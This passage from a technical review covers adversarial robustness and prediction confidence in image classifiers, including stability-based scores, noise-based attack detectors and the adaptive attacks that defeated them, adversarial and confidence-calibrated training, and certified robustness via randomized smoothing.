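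One of its theorems suggests why. Let a be the predicted class on the clean image, b the predicted class after the change, and d the list of changes in the logits.

1. The clean margin m is at most z_a − z_b, because b is either the runner-up or a lower class.
2. For b to overtake a, the change must close this gap, so d_b − d_a is at least z_a − z_b.
3. The difference between two entries of d is at most √2 times the length of d.

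A perturbation can change the label only if m ≤ √2 × ‖d‖, where m is the margin between the top two logits and d is the change in the logit vector. For example, a small rotation that moves the logits by a length of 2 can change the label only where the margin is about 2.8 or less. When a transformation moves most images' logits by similar amounts, it mainly changes the labels of predictions with small margins, which already have low confidence or at least a second class with a nearly equal score.

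Stability can also be measured across a model's training. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) saves the network at T points and checks whether each saved version agrees with the final label. It then sums the disagreements, weighting one at point t by (t/T)^k because later disagreements are a stronger sign of error. With k = 2 and ten saved versions, a disagreement at the ninth adds 0.81 to the score and one at the second adds 0.04. The input never changes, so this score measures something different from resistance to perturbation.

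### Changing the pixels that matter

Random noise is a weak test partly because most of its effects cancel. Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, concentrate the changes on the pixels that contributed most to the decision:

1. Compute each pixel's attribution A_j, which is its contribution to the predicted class's logit compared with a baseline such as a black image.
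2. Create altered copies of the image by choosing pixels with probability proportional to |A_j / x_j|, where x_j is the pixel's value, and setting them to the baseline.
3. Run the network on these copies. The score is the share that keep the original label.

In a linear model with a black baseline, the attribution of a pixel is w_j x_j, so the ratio in the second step is the size of the pixel's weight. The method therefore tends to change the pixels the logit is most sensitive to. Jha and colleagues show that the same ratio approximates sensitivity in a deep network if the linear part of the attribution dominates.

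In one example, a network correctly labelled a photograph of a sailing boat, and the label stayed the same when the researchers removed the pixels with the highest attributions. They then added a printed-looking patch that made the network label the picture "banana". Removing the highest-attribution pixels from the patched picture often restored the original label, because the wrong label depended on a small part of the picture.

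On MNIST, 70% of ordinary digits scored above 0.85. With the same digit classifier, only 19% of clothing pictures and 26% of NotMNIST letters scored that high. A threshold of 0.85 would reject most of the unfamiliar images, but also 30% of the digits. Scores were also low for most ImageNet pictures altered by FGSM, PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack or adversarial patches.

None of these attacks tried to raise the score. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can manipulate attributions too, but argue that fooling the model and its score together is harder than fooling the model alone. That is true, but the records of DkNN and the Bayesian methods show that attackers may still be able to do both.

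### Credibility as a trade-off

Chamon, Paternain and Ribeiro (2020), in *Trust but Verify*, let the input itself determine how large the perturbation should be. Write ℓ_k(x) for the network's loss if class k were correct, which is −ln p_k(x). With equal weights for the classes, their method looks for the input x that minimises

‖x − x₀‖² + (1/γ) × Σ_k ℓ_k(x)²,

where x₀ is the original image and γ sets the price of changing it. The first term keeps x close to the original. The second falls when every class becomes more plausible, and it is very large when the network gives most classes almost no probability.

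Suppose a ten-class network gives nine classes a probability of e^(−10) each. Each of those classes has a loss of 10, and their squared losses add up to 900. If all ten classes were equally likely, the sum would be 53. With γ = 200, the value Chamon and colleagues used for most tests, that reduction would justify an L2 change to the input of at most about 2.1. The search stops when the penalty for a further change would exceed the reduction in the sum. The losses at that point determine each class's credibility, so a class that still leads does so even after the search has changed the input to make the other classes more likely.

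On clean CIFAR-10 images, choosing the most credible class was less accurate than the ordinary softmax prediction, but it was far more accurate under PGD. Chamon and colleagues report that the attack reduced accuracy by 17% with their method and by almost 78% without it. At a budget of 0.03, the credibility method stayed above 23% accuracy, while in half of the runs the ordinary ResNet classified only one of the 1,000 test images correctly. At 0.01, the softmax classifier had to reject more than 70% of the images to match the credibility method's accuracy on all of them.

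The method can also distinguish models with similar accuracy. A ResNet and a DenseNet had validation accuracies of 93% and 94%, but the search changed the ResNet's scores considerably, while the DenseNet remained fairly certain about some images. The robustness figures are less reliable because Chamon and colleagues tested only PGD. An adaptive attacker would look for an image whose top class is still wrong after the search.

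### Perturbing the model instead of the input

In *Robustness and uncertainty* (2025), Detavernier and De Bock use "robustness" to mean stability under a different kind of change. They leave the input alone and perturb the probability distribution that the classifier has learned, to measure how wrong that distribution could be before a particular prediction changed. *Robustness quantification* (2025), their earlier paper, defines the score as the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.

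They use naive Bayes classifiers, which estimate the joint probability of a class and a set of features by treating the features as independent within each class. One of their scores mixes the learned distribution P with any other distribution Q, in the proportions 1 − ε and ε. The worst Q for a prediction puts all its weight on the same features with the runner-up class. If p₁ and p₂ are the joint probabilities of those features with the predicted class and the runner-up, the prediction changes when

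ε / (1 − ε) = p₁ − p₂.

Stability differs from confidence because it depends on how common the features are. For two classes with p₁ = 0.009 and p₂ = 0.001, confidence is 0.9 and the prediction tolerates an ε of about 0.8%. A combination of features that is 100 times rarer, with p₁ = 0.00009 and p₂ = 0.00001, also has a confidence of 0.9 but tolerates only 0.008%. A small error in the learned distribution matters more where there are few examples.

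Detavernier and De Bock compared this "global" score and a "local" version, which perturbs the separate parts of the naive Bayes model, with the entropy of the prediction. They rejected the least reliable predictions first and averaged the accuracy of the rest over all rejection rates. To combine two scores, they took a weighted average of each input's place in the two rankings, with the weight chosen on the training set. Six of the 14 rows in their results show the range:

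| Data | Entropy | Global robustness | Local robustness | Entropy and local robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Solar flares, larger set | 86.0% | 86.9% | 89.3% | 88.7% |
| Student results, Portuguese | 89.0% | 89.5% | 92.8% | 90.9% |
| Adult income | 93.0% | 76.9% | 90.7% | 93.0% |
| Heart scans (SPECT) | 94.6% | 57.4% | 89.2% | 94.6% |
| Poll on healthy ageing | 49.6% | 51.6% | 50.2% | 49.2% |

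Global robustness beat entropy on three of the 14 data sets, and local robustness beat it on six. The combination was usually the best or a close second, though not on the poll. Averages can also hide useful differences. When the system rejected 10% of cases in the breast cancer data, combining entropy with global robustness left less than half as many errors as entropy alone.

Global robustness did very poorly on the heart scans, which is a reason not to use stability alone. In data with many features, some combinations of feature values are far rarer than others, so the global score may rank inputs mainly by rarity. *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) again found the two approaches complementary, and *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026) extends the method to another type of model. These studies support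 using stability as a second source of information about model error, but they don't test attacks on the input.

### Detectors based on reactions to noise

Several attack detectors rely on the assumption that adversarial examples are unusually fragile. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (2019) looks for large changes in the class probabilities after a natural transformation of the image. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, use random noise instead and also examine the direction of the change.

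For each class other than the predicted one, Roth and colleagues measure how much noise narrows the gap between that class's logit and the predicted class's. They average this over many noisy copies and compare it with the normal amount for that pair of classes. In an attacked image, noise partly undoes the perturbation, so the gap between the true class and the predicted one narrows. In their experiments, the predicted class's logit usually remained higher, so a plain vote over noisy copies would not have detected the change.

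On CIFAR-10, the test detected 99.1% of PGD attacks on a WideResNet and wrongly flagged 0.2% of clean images. When the attacker averaged the gradient over 100 noisy copies of the image at each step, the test detected only 71.4% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4.5% of clean images.

On average, attacked images were farther from a decision boundary than natural ones (an L2 distance of 0.37 versus 0.27), because PGD keeps perturbing an image after its label has changed. A system that gave more trust to predictions farther from a boundary would have tended to prefer the attacked images.

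Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, argued that natural images resist random noise but are easy to attack. To make an adversarial image resist noise, an attacker has to push it far past the decision boundary, where it becomes unusually hard to attack. Their detector therefore rejects an image if its predicted probabilities change too much under noise, or if the prediction is so stable that a gradient attack needs too many steps to change the label.

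The table shows the share of attacks that each test detected on ImageNet, with thresholds that rejected 20% of clean images. The attacker used PGD adapted to the detector. The last row is for the full detector, which also counts the steps needed to reach any other class.

| Test | Attacker's step size 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction to noise | 58.5% | 13.2% | 6.6% |
| Steps to a chosen other class | 20.5% | 64.9% | 72.4% |
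| Full detector | 49.4% | 49.0% | 61.2% |

Larger steps helped the attacker pass the noise test but fail the other test, as Yu and colleagues had predicted. Their detector was slow, taking about five seconds per natural image. Its worst detection rate on CIFAR-10 was 37.4%, but a similar earlier detector caught almost nothing under comparable attacks.

### How adaptive attacks defeated them

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked 13 published defences, including these two, and got past all of them. They explain that fragility results from Carlini and Wagner's attack and abnormally high confidence from PGD, and that a wrong prediction need not have either.

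To defeat Roth and colleagues' test, the attackers chose a clean image from another class and altered the input until its logits matched that image's. This gave the wrong prediction an ordinary level of confidence. The detector then caught 17% of attacks, or 10% when it used ten kinds of noise. It caught none when the attackers also averaged the logit matching over noisy copies of the input. The perturbation budget was 8/255, the same as in the original CIFAR-10 experiments.

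An attack on Yu and colleagues' detector made a high-confidence adversarial example and then moved it gradually back towards the original image. A binary search between the two often found a point that resisted noise but was still close enough to the decision boundary to pass as natural. The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10, with no detections, and to below 1% on ImageNet.

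An error in the detector's code contributed to this result by leaving out the step in PGD that takes the sign of the gradient. This made the number of steps a poor measure of distance. Tramèr and colleagues think a corrected version would probably have done better. They also expect their logit-matching attack to work less well on networks trained to resist attacks, because in such networks it is hard to give an altered image the internal features of another class.

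These defeats show that an attacker can make a wrong prediction look as stable as a natural one under the specific changes that a detector tests. They don't refute the idea that a fragile prediction deserves suspicion. A later section covers an attack on a stability score for vision-language models.

### Stable and wrong, unstable and right

The claim also has problems that don't depend on an attacker's skill. Stability compares a model's answers with one another, not with the true label. A program that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly stable because no perturbation changes its label or scores. If one picture in ten shows a cat, the program is wrong 90% of the time. All its predictions tie on stability, so the stability score has an AUROC of 0.5 for separating correct predictions from wrong ones.

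Real models can resemble this program on part of their inputs. Suppose a hospital with many pneumonia patients puts a bright metal marker in the corner of every X-ray, and a classifier learns to rely on the marker instead of the lungs. It will diagnose pneumonia in a healthy patient from that hospital. Faint changes to the pixels don't remove the marker, so the wrong prediction is stable and probably confident.

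Jha and colleagues' method might catch this mistake, because the marker would have a high attribution and removing it could change the label. But some tasks unavoidably depend on a few pixels, so the method might also give a low score to a correct diagnosis that rests on one small shadow in the lung.

Some predictions should be unstable. Suppose a program checks whether an applicant's income is above a legal limit of 30,000. For an income of 30,001, the correct answer is "yes", and it changes if the income falls by two. The answer is still certain if the record is exact, but if the record could be wrong by 500, the instability is a good reason to check it. For a handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9, even the best possible classifier may give "4" a probability of 55%, and both the low confidence and the instability are then appropriate.

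A model can also be too stable. In the earlier MNIST example, an L2 change of 3.4 concentrated on a few strokes could turn a 4 into a 9. A classifier whose label stays "4" for every change up to 3.5 would mislabel that 9. More generally, if two images of different classes are a distance D apart, a classifier that is stable to a distance greater than D around either one must mislabel at least one of them. An attacker can exploit this by changing what the picture shows while the label stays the same, and none of the three measures of stability would detect the error.

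### When stability is a reason for trust

A label that changes under a small perturbation is a sound warning if the perturbation could occur in practice and could not have altered the true class. If a classifier gives different labels to two versions of the same cat photo, at least one label is wrong. The original label may still be correct, so the right response is usually a second check. On clean images, softmax confidence may already provide most of this warning.

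Stability is a much weaker reason to trust a prediction, but a limited version of the claim can be proved. Suppose an attacker can change an image by at most ε, without altering its true class. Suppose also that a system accepts a prediction only if it can prove that no change of up to ε to the image it receives would alter the predicted label.

1. The original image lies within ε of the one received.
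2. The classifier must therefore give the original the same label.
3. If the classifier was right about the original, the accepted prediction is also right.

The attacker can't create new accepted errors. If the classifier misclassifies 50 of 1,000 original images, at most 50 wrong predictions can be accepted. Those 50 might be confident mistakes caused by a misleading marker, and the proof doesn't remove them.

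The limit applies to the number of errors, not their share of accepted predictions. An attacker could move the 950 correctly classified images close to a boundary, so that the system rejects them, and leave the 50 misclassified images unchanged. Every accepted prediction would then be wrong. To prevent this, the label must be stable within 2ε of the original image, so that it is still stable within ε of the attacked image. Tramèr's theorem about detectors involves the same factor of two.

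The argument requires a proof that covers every possible change. A failed attack doesn't provide one, and neither do noise samples by themselves, although a later section explains how a vote over noisy copies can lead to a provable bound. Ordinary networks are also far too fragile to pass the test. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 can have an L2 length of up to 1.74 on the usual pixel scale. If Roth and colleagues' distances use the same scale, the average natural image was 0.27 from a label change, so requiring stability across the attacker's whole budget would reject almost everything.

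## What does training against attacks do to a model's confidence?

Ordinary training measures a network's loss only on the training images, so it does not penalise the network for mislabelling slightly altered versions of them. Adversarial training instead measures the loss on the altered versions that raise it most within the attacker's limits, which pushes the decision boundaries away from the training images. Adversarial training is still the most effective general defence against small perturbations. It also makes most networks less confident, which is not always an improvement.

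### An attack inside the training loop

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one problem inside another:

min_w E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f(x + δ; w), y) ].

Here w stands for the network's weights, y is the correct label of image x, L is the loss, and E is the average over the training data. The inner search looks for the perturbation with the highest loss, and the outer one looks for weights that keep that loss low. In practice, the two alternate:

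1. Take a batch of training images and run PGD on each, within the budget ε.
2. Compute the loss on the attacked images with their correct labels.
3. Adjust the weights to lower that loss, then attack the next batch with the new weights.

Some later versions of adversarial training attack only half of each batch. TRADES keeps the ordinary loss on clean images and adds a penalty for any difference between the network's probabilities on the clean and attacked versions of each image. Adversarial weight perturbation also disturbs the weights during training, so that the network doesn't depend on their exact values.

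### Current accuracy and its price

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* trained several of these versions under the same conditions. The table gives results for a WideResNet with basic data augmentation and an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard set of white-box and black-box attacks. IKL-AT is a recent relative of TRADES, and the last row is the paper's own method.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
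|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.1% | 51.6% | 60.6% | 27.6% |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 52.9% | 60.8% | 27.4% |
| TRADES with weight perturbation | 84.9% | 55.9% | 61.0% | 28.9% |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 65.1% | 30.8% |
| Evidential adversarial training | 88.2% | 55.4% | 66.0% | 27.8% |

Even the most robust of these networks correctly classifies only 56% of CIFAR-10 images under attack. Larger networks and extra training data help. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues noted in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) that the best CIFAR-10 models on the public leaderboard *RobustBench* reached only about 67% at the time. RobustBench also uses AutoAttack, but its maintainers invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, since a fixed set can miss weaknesses.

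Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) trained the same small ResNet on CIFAR-10 in three ways. Its clean error rate was 8.3% with ordinary training, 16.6% when half of each batch was attacked, and 19.4% when the whole batch was. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) found that 11 adversarially trained ImageNet models averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 82% for their ordinary counterparts. Qian and Xing cite proofs that some loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable for linear models. Across all 326 of Hesse and colleagues' models, however, the more accurate ones also tended to be more robust, so a better architecture or more data can improve both.

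The inner search also makes training much slower, though it doesn't slow the finished network. Stutz and colleagues used 40 steps of PGD, each requiring a forward and a backward pass through the network. Training with every image attacked therefore takes about 41 times as much computation as ordinary training. In the 2026 benchmark, 200 passes through CIFAR-10 would take about 20 hours with the evidential method and 30 with TRADES and weight perturbation.

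### Why robust models are less confident

Adversarial training lowers confidence even though the training target is still 100% probability on the correct class. This is probably because the network can't classify many of the attacked images correctly, and the training loss is very high for confident mistakes.

A two-class model shows the effect. Let z be the logit of the correct class minus that of the other class. Suppose that under attack, 60% of the training images have z = +m and the other 40% have z = −m. Making all the weights larger increases m, which lowers the loss on the correctly classified images but raises it on the misclassified ones. The average loss is

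0.6 × ln(1 + e^(−m)) + 0.4 × ln(1 + e^m).

The average training loss is smallest when the model's confidence, 1/(1 + e^(−m)), equals 0.6, which gives m ≈ 0.41. The model learns to be 60% confident on attacked images because it is right about 60% of them. Ordinary training doesn't limit confidence this way, because a large network gets nearly every training image right.

On easy data, an adversarially trained network can fit the attacked images too, so training does little to lower its confidence. When Stutz and colleagues gradually blended a handwritten 2 into a 7, an adversarially trained MNIST network remained highly confident even about blends that resembled neither digit.

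Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, made the broadest comparison. They took 71 robust models from the leaderboard and, for each architecture, trained an ordinary counterpart without attacks or extra data. They measured overconfidence as a model's mean confidence in its wrong predictions.

The robust models were consistently less overconfident, even on clean images. Under PGD, the ordinary CIFAR models were more confident in their wrong predictions than in their right ones, while the robust models' confidence still separated the two. On clean images, confidence separated right from wrong predictions about equally well in both groups. Under Square Attack, a black-box method, it did so almost as well in ordinary models as in robust ones. The robust models' advantage in separating right from wrong predictions therefore appears mainly under the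 kind of attack used in training. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that robust models overfit to gradient attacks.

Architecture also influenced confidence. Among the robust models, one with a learned activation function and one with a different way of shrinking its internal feature maps kept high confidence in correct predictions and low confidence in wrong ones. These are single examples, so they suggest a direction for research more than a general rule.

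### Lower confidence is not better calibration

Lowering all of a model's scores makes it less overconfident but may make it underconfident. In the two-class example, suppose the attack had lowered every z by 1. The clean images would then have z values of about 1.41 and 0.59, so the model would classify all of them correctly, but with a mean confidence of only 74%. It would be perfectly calibrated under attack, with 60% confidence and 60% accuracy, but would have an ECE of 26% on clean images.

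The evidence on real networks is mixed. Grabinski and colleagues report a mean ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images of 0.19 for robust models and 0.67 for ordinary ones. The 0.67 can't be a standard ECE, because an ordinary network that is over 90% accurate and almost always confident has an ECE below 0.10, however badly it ranks its predictions. They also write that robust models are "not always better calibrated", especially on clean data.

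Hesse and colleagues found a slight change in the opposite direction. Their measure of calibration error, which combines ECE with a related measure, averaged 0.0068 for the 11 adversarially trained models and 0.0056 for their counterparts. The difference could easily be due to chance, and they found no significant correlation between robustness and calibration across the 326 models. The three robust WideResNets that Obadinma and colleagues tested were also less well calibrated on clean images than an ordinary ResNet.

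Anyone who needs good calibration therefore has to train for it or measure it separately on clean and attacked inputs. In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) search for inputs that expose underconfidence and add them to training alongside ordinary adversarial examples. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* makes calibration an explicit goal when training CLIP against attacks. At a budget of 2/255, it reports higher accuracy and a lower ECE under AutoAttack than earlier methods.

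### Lower confidence as a way to reject attacks

Adversarial training protects a model against the attacks used in training, but the protection can end abruptly when attacks get larger. Stutz and colleagues trained an MNIST network at an L-infinity budget of 0.3. Its error rate under attack was 1.7% at that budget and 100% at 0.4. They attribute this to training the network to be highly confident everywhere within the budget, a pattern that can't be sensibly extended to larger perturbations because these eventually reach images of other classes.

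Their alternative, confidence-calibrated adversarial training, asks the network to become less certain as the perturbation grows. A system can then reject attacked inputs with an ordinary confidence threshold. For each batch, the procedure is:

1. Leave half of the images clean and train on them with their usual labels.
2. For each of the others, search within the budget for the perturbation δ that gives any wrong class the highest probability.
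3. Compute λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖/ε))^ρ, where ‖δ‖ is the L-infinity norm and ρ = 10.
4. Replace the usual label with a target that gives every class a probability of (1 − λ)/K, plus λ for the correct class.
5. Minimise −Σ_k t_k ln f_k(x + δ), where t_k is the target for class k and f_k is the network's probability for it.

With ten classes, the target probability for the correct class starts at 1.00 and falls to 0.55 at a fifteenth of the perturbation budget, 0.20 at a fifth and 0.10 at the full budget. At 0.10 all the classes have the same target, and the network can keep predicting equal probabilities beyond the budget without contradiction.

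This also reduces the conflict with clean accuracy. Suppose the data consist of two points, exactly ε apart, with different labels, and 80% of examples fall on one of them. An attacker can turn either point into the other, so standard adversarial training trains the model to predict both labels at both points. The model can do no better than predict the common label everywhere, which gives a 20% error rate. The new method trains the model to predict the correct label on clean examples and equal probabilities on attacked ones, so the correct label gets the higher probability at both points.

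Stutz and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it accepted 99% of correctly classified clean images. They used seven kinds of attack, including versions that raised confidence in a wrong class, and kept the worst result for each image. The table gives the error rate among images that still have an accepted version within the budget. In standard adversarial training here, half of each batch consists of attacked images. In the last column, the attacker can redraw a border three pixels wide.

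| Data and training | Clean | L-infinity 0.03 (used in training) | L-infinity 0.06 | L2, budget 2 | Border |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, standard | 2.5% | 56.0% | 88.4% | 99.4% | 33.6% |
| SVHN, confidence-calibrated | 2.1% | 39.1% | 53.1% | 29.0% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 15.5% | 62.7% | 93.7% | 98.4% | 78.7% |
| CIFAR-10, confidence-calibrated | 6.7% | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% | 66.1% |

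On house numbers, confidence-calibrated training did better on every measure. On CIFAR-10, it more than halved the clean error and nearly halved the error under L2 attacks, but it was slightly worse against the L-infinity attack used in training and almost useless at twice that perturbation size. A larger network trained with TRADES had error rates of 43.5% and 81.0% in those two L-infinity tests. The clearest gain was on random images that an attacker had optimised for high confidence. The confidence-calibrated network rejected all of them, whereas the standard network accepted 75% on CIFAR-10.

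The SVHN figure of 39.1% combines 84 runs of the attacks. The best single run produced an error rate of 23.6%, while one run against standard adversarial training reached 52.1%, close to the combined rate of 56.0%. The confidence-calibrated network is harder to attack, but this also makes it easier to overestimate its robustness, and a longer search might find more errors.

### What later tests found

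Chen and colleagues tested the method again on MNIST at a budget of 0.4. It succeeded on 75.5% of the digits, counting rejected attacks as successes, so it failed on 24.5%. Stutz and colleagues had reported an error rate of 11.9% at the same budget. The two measures differ. Chen and colleagues count rejected clean digits as failures, but these were only 1.8% of the total. Stronger attacks probably explain much of the gap, though the trained networks may also have differed.

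Chen and colleagues mainly object that an attacker can easily make the network reject images. For 99.3% of the test digits, a change of 0.02 or less per pixel was enough. This follows from the training target, which assigns the correct class a probability of only 0.55 at a change of 0.02, a fifteenth of the training budget of 0.3. The network is therefore vulnerable to an attacker who wants to overload human reviewers. For a self-driving car, rejecting a slightly altered speed-limit sign may be almost as bad as misreading it.

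They propose penalizing each rejection, more heavily for smaller perturbations. They also prove how well a two-class system can do under such penalties. The system uses a classifier that never rejects, but adds a rule that rejects every input within δε of its decision boundary, where ε is the attack budget and δ is a fraction. It must correctly classify inputs perturbed by up to αε, and may either correctly classify or reject those with larger perturbations, up to ε.

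- If it accepts a wrong label, the input must be at least δε beyond the boundary, so the boundary is within (1 − δ)ε of the clean image.
- If it rejects an input within αε of the clean image, the boundary is within (α + δ)ε of that image.

The system's failure rate is therefore at most the original classifier's error rate at the larger of these two distances. With α = ½ and δ = ¼, both distances are ¾ε. With α = 0 and δ = ½, the larger is ½ε, which gives the same factor of two as Tramèr's theorem. Chen and colleagues' own method, which accepts a prediction only if it stays consistent for nearby inputs, reduced the combined loss from errors and rejections on CIFAR-10 by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods.

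*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) identifies another weakness. Confidence-calibrated training sets a target for the true class, but the system applies its threshold to the highest probability of any class. On a misclassified input these are different classes, so a low probability for the true class doesn't ensure low confidence. Rejection would be easy if the true class's probability were available, because among predictions with confidence above 0.5, it is above 0.5 when the prediction is right and below 0.5 when it is wrong. The true class is unknown when the classifier is in use, so the paper's method trains an extra output to estimate this probability.

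### Evidential adversarial training

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, published in July 2026, tries to keep the uncertainty score reliable without making every attacked input uncertain. Its evidential network gives each class a number α_k that represents the evidence for it. Training works as follows:

1. Compute the α values for the clean image, and take their logarithms.
2. Use PGD to find the perturbation within the budget that changes these logarithms the most. The attack therefore targets the evidence as well as the label.
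3. Minimise a loss that rewards evidence for the correct class on the clean image and discourages evidence for wrong ones, plus β times the difference between the clean and attacked logarithms.

Limiting changes in the logarithms of the α values limits changes in both the class probabilities and the total evidence. If no logarithm changes by more than 0.1, the total evidence changes by at most about 11% and each class probability by at most about 22%. Comparing the α values themselves instead lowered average accuracy on clean and attacked images from 71.5% to 67.3%.

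The benchmark judges selective prediction by the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve (AUGRC). This is the share of all inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong, averaged over all acceptance rates, so lower is better. For accuracy a and AUROC A, it equals

(1 − A) × a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2.

The table compares standard and evidential adversarial training for a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, with basic augmentation and AutoAttack at 8/255.

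| Inputs | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, evidential | AUROC, standard | AUROC, evidential | AUGRC, standard | AUGRC, evidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 81.9% | 84.2% | 0.836 | 0.822 | 4.08% | 3.63% |
| Attacked | 48.1% | 50.9% | 0.961 | 0.957 | 14.44% | 13.13% |
| Corrupted | 73.7% | 76.0% | 0.820 | 0.804 | 6.95% | 6.46% |

The evidential network accepts fewer errors on average, but only because it makes fewer. It ranks its predictions slightly worse in all three conditions. Under attack, AUGRC depends almost entirely on accuracy. With the standard network's accuracy of 48.1%, even a perfect ranking would give an AUGRC of 13.5%.

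The evidential method's advantage also depends on the network and the augmentation. With two other kinds of augmentation, blanking out squares and applying a learned mix of edits, the small standard network had a lower AUGRC on clean and corrupted images. With the larger WideResNet, the evidential method did better in all three conditions under every augmentation tested. Part of that gain comes from weight perturbation, which the standard baseline lacks. In one test on the WideResNet, the average AUGRC on clean and attacked images was 6.7% with weight perturbation, 8.2% without it, and 7.9% for standard adversarial training.

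Across the benchmark, models that were more accurate under attack were not reliably better at selective prediction. IKL-AT was more accurate than standard adversarial training on average but had a slightly worse AUGRC. To keep errors to at most 5% of accepted predictions, three of the strongest earlier methods could accept only 18% to 26% of attacked images.

The high AUROC under attack is probably too optimistic, because AutoAttack is designed to change labels, not to make the model confident in the wrong ones. One standard WideResNet had a worse AUGRC under 100 steps of PGD (15.5%) than under AutoAttack (12.2%), although AutoAttack generally causes more errors. The evidential method also did worse under PGD but still scored best. Unlike Feng and colleagues' PGD+, neither attack is built to keep uncertainty low once the label has changed, so the evidential method's scores have not yet been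 tested against an attack designed to defeat them.

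## What can be guaranteed about confidence under perturbation?

The measured robustness of an adversarially trained network depends on the attacks used to test it, and a better attack may do more damage. A certificate is a proof that, whatever the attack, no perturbation within a stated budget can change the label of a particular input or move its score beyond a stated limit. Such proofs are hard to obtain directly for a large network, so randomized smoothing instead provides a guarantee for a vote over the network's predictions on many noisy copies of the input.

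### Why a vote cannot change quickly

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from an ordinary "base" classifier. It makes many copies of the input, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and has the base classifier label them all. The most common label is the prediction. Let p be its vote share, meaning the probability that a noisy copy gets this label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that after an L2 change of size r, the vote share is still at least

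Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

Here Φ(t) is the share of a bell curve that lies below t standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. The argument runs as follows:

1. The noisy copies of the original input form a cloud around it. The noisy copies of the attacked input form an identical cloud, shifted by r. The two clouds contain the same points, but with different frequencies.
2. All we know about the base classifier is that it gives the winning label to a share p of the original cloud. For the worst case, imagine an opponent who decides which points get that label. The chosen points must make up a share p of the original cloud, and the opponent wants them to make up as little as possible of the shifted one.
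3. The opponent should choose points that are common in the original cloud and rare in the shifted one. How much more common a point is in one cloud than in the other depends only on how far it lies in the direction of the shift. The best choice is therefore everything on the near side of a flat boundary at right angles to the shift.
4. To enclose a share p of the original cloud, this boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original input. The attacked input is closer to it by r. Dividing the remaining distance by σ and applying Φ gives the bound.

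If p = 0.99 and r = σ = 0.25, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and r/σ is 1, so the vote share can't fall below Φ(2.33 − 1), or 0.91. The label can't change while its share is above one half, which holds for every r below σΦ⁻¹(p). This limit is the certified radius, which is 0.58 here.

| Vote share p | Certified radius | Lowest share after a change of σ/2 | Lowest share after a change of σ |
|---|---|---|---|
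| 0.60 | 0.25σ | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 0.90 | 1.28σ | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 0.999 | 3.09σ | 0.995 | 0.98 |

The section on random noise used the same expression to estimate the distance to a network's nearest error, an estimate that is correct only if the network's boundary is flat. For the vote, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the bound holds for any base classifier. The base classifier may still mislabel an image very close to the original, as long as such images are rare in the cloud.

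If we also know that no other label has a vote share above q, the radius becomes σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). With p = 0.60 and q = 0.10, this is 0.77σ, three times the radius in the table. *Position* (2025) describes this kind of worst-case analysis as the best-performing way to derive certificates from smoothing, ahead of methods based on differential privacy and Rényi divergence. Cohen and colleagues also proved that this is the largest radius that can be guaranteed from p and q alone, because for any larger perturbation, some classifier with the same vote shares would change its label.

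### Sampling, cost and accuracy

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its vote share, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that was too large. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p is 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.8σ. A million copies would raise the limit to about 4.3σ. Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies, and took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 copies.

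The base classifier has to recognise noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on noisy images. More noise allows larger certified radii but hides more of the image. The table gives their ImageNet results, with the best of their noise levels for each radius. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size.

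| | L2 radius 0.5 | L2 radius 1.0 | L2 radius 2.0 | L2 radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Ordinary accuracy of the same classifier | 67% | 57% | 57% | 44% |
| Noise σ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An L2 change of 1.0 is enough to alter 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness steps each, or 100 pixels by 25.

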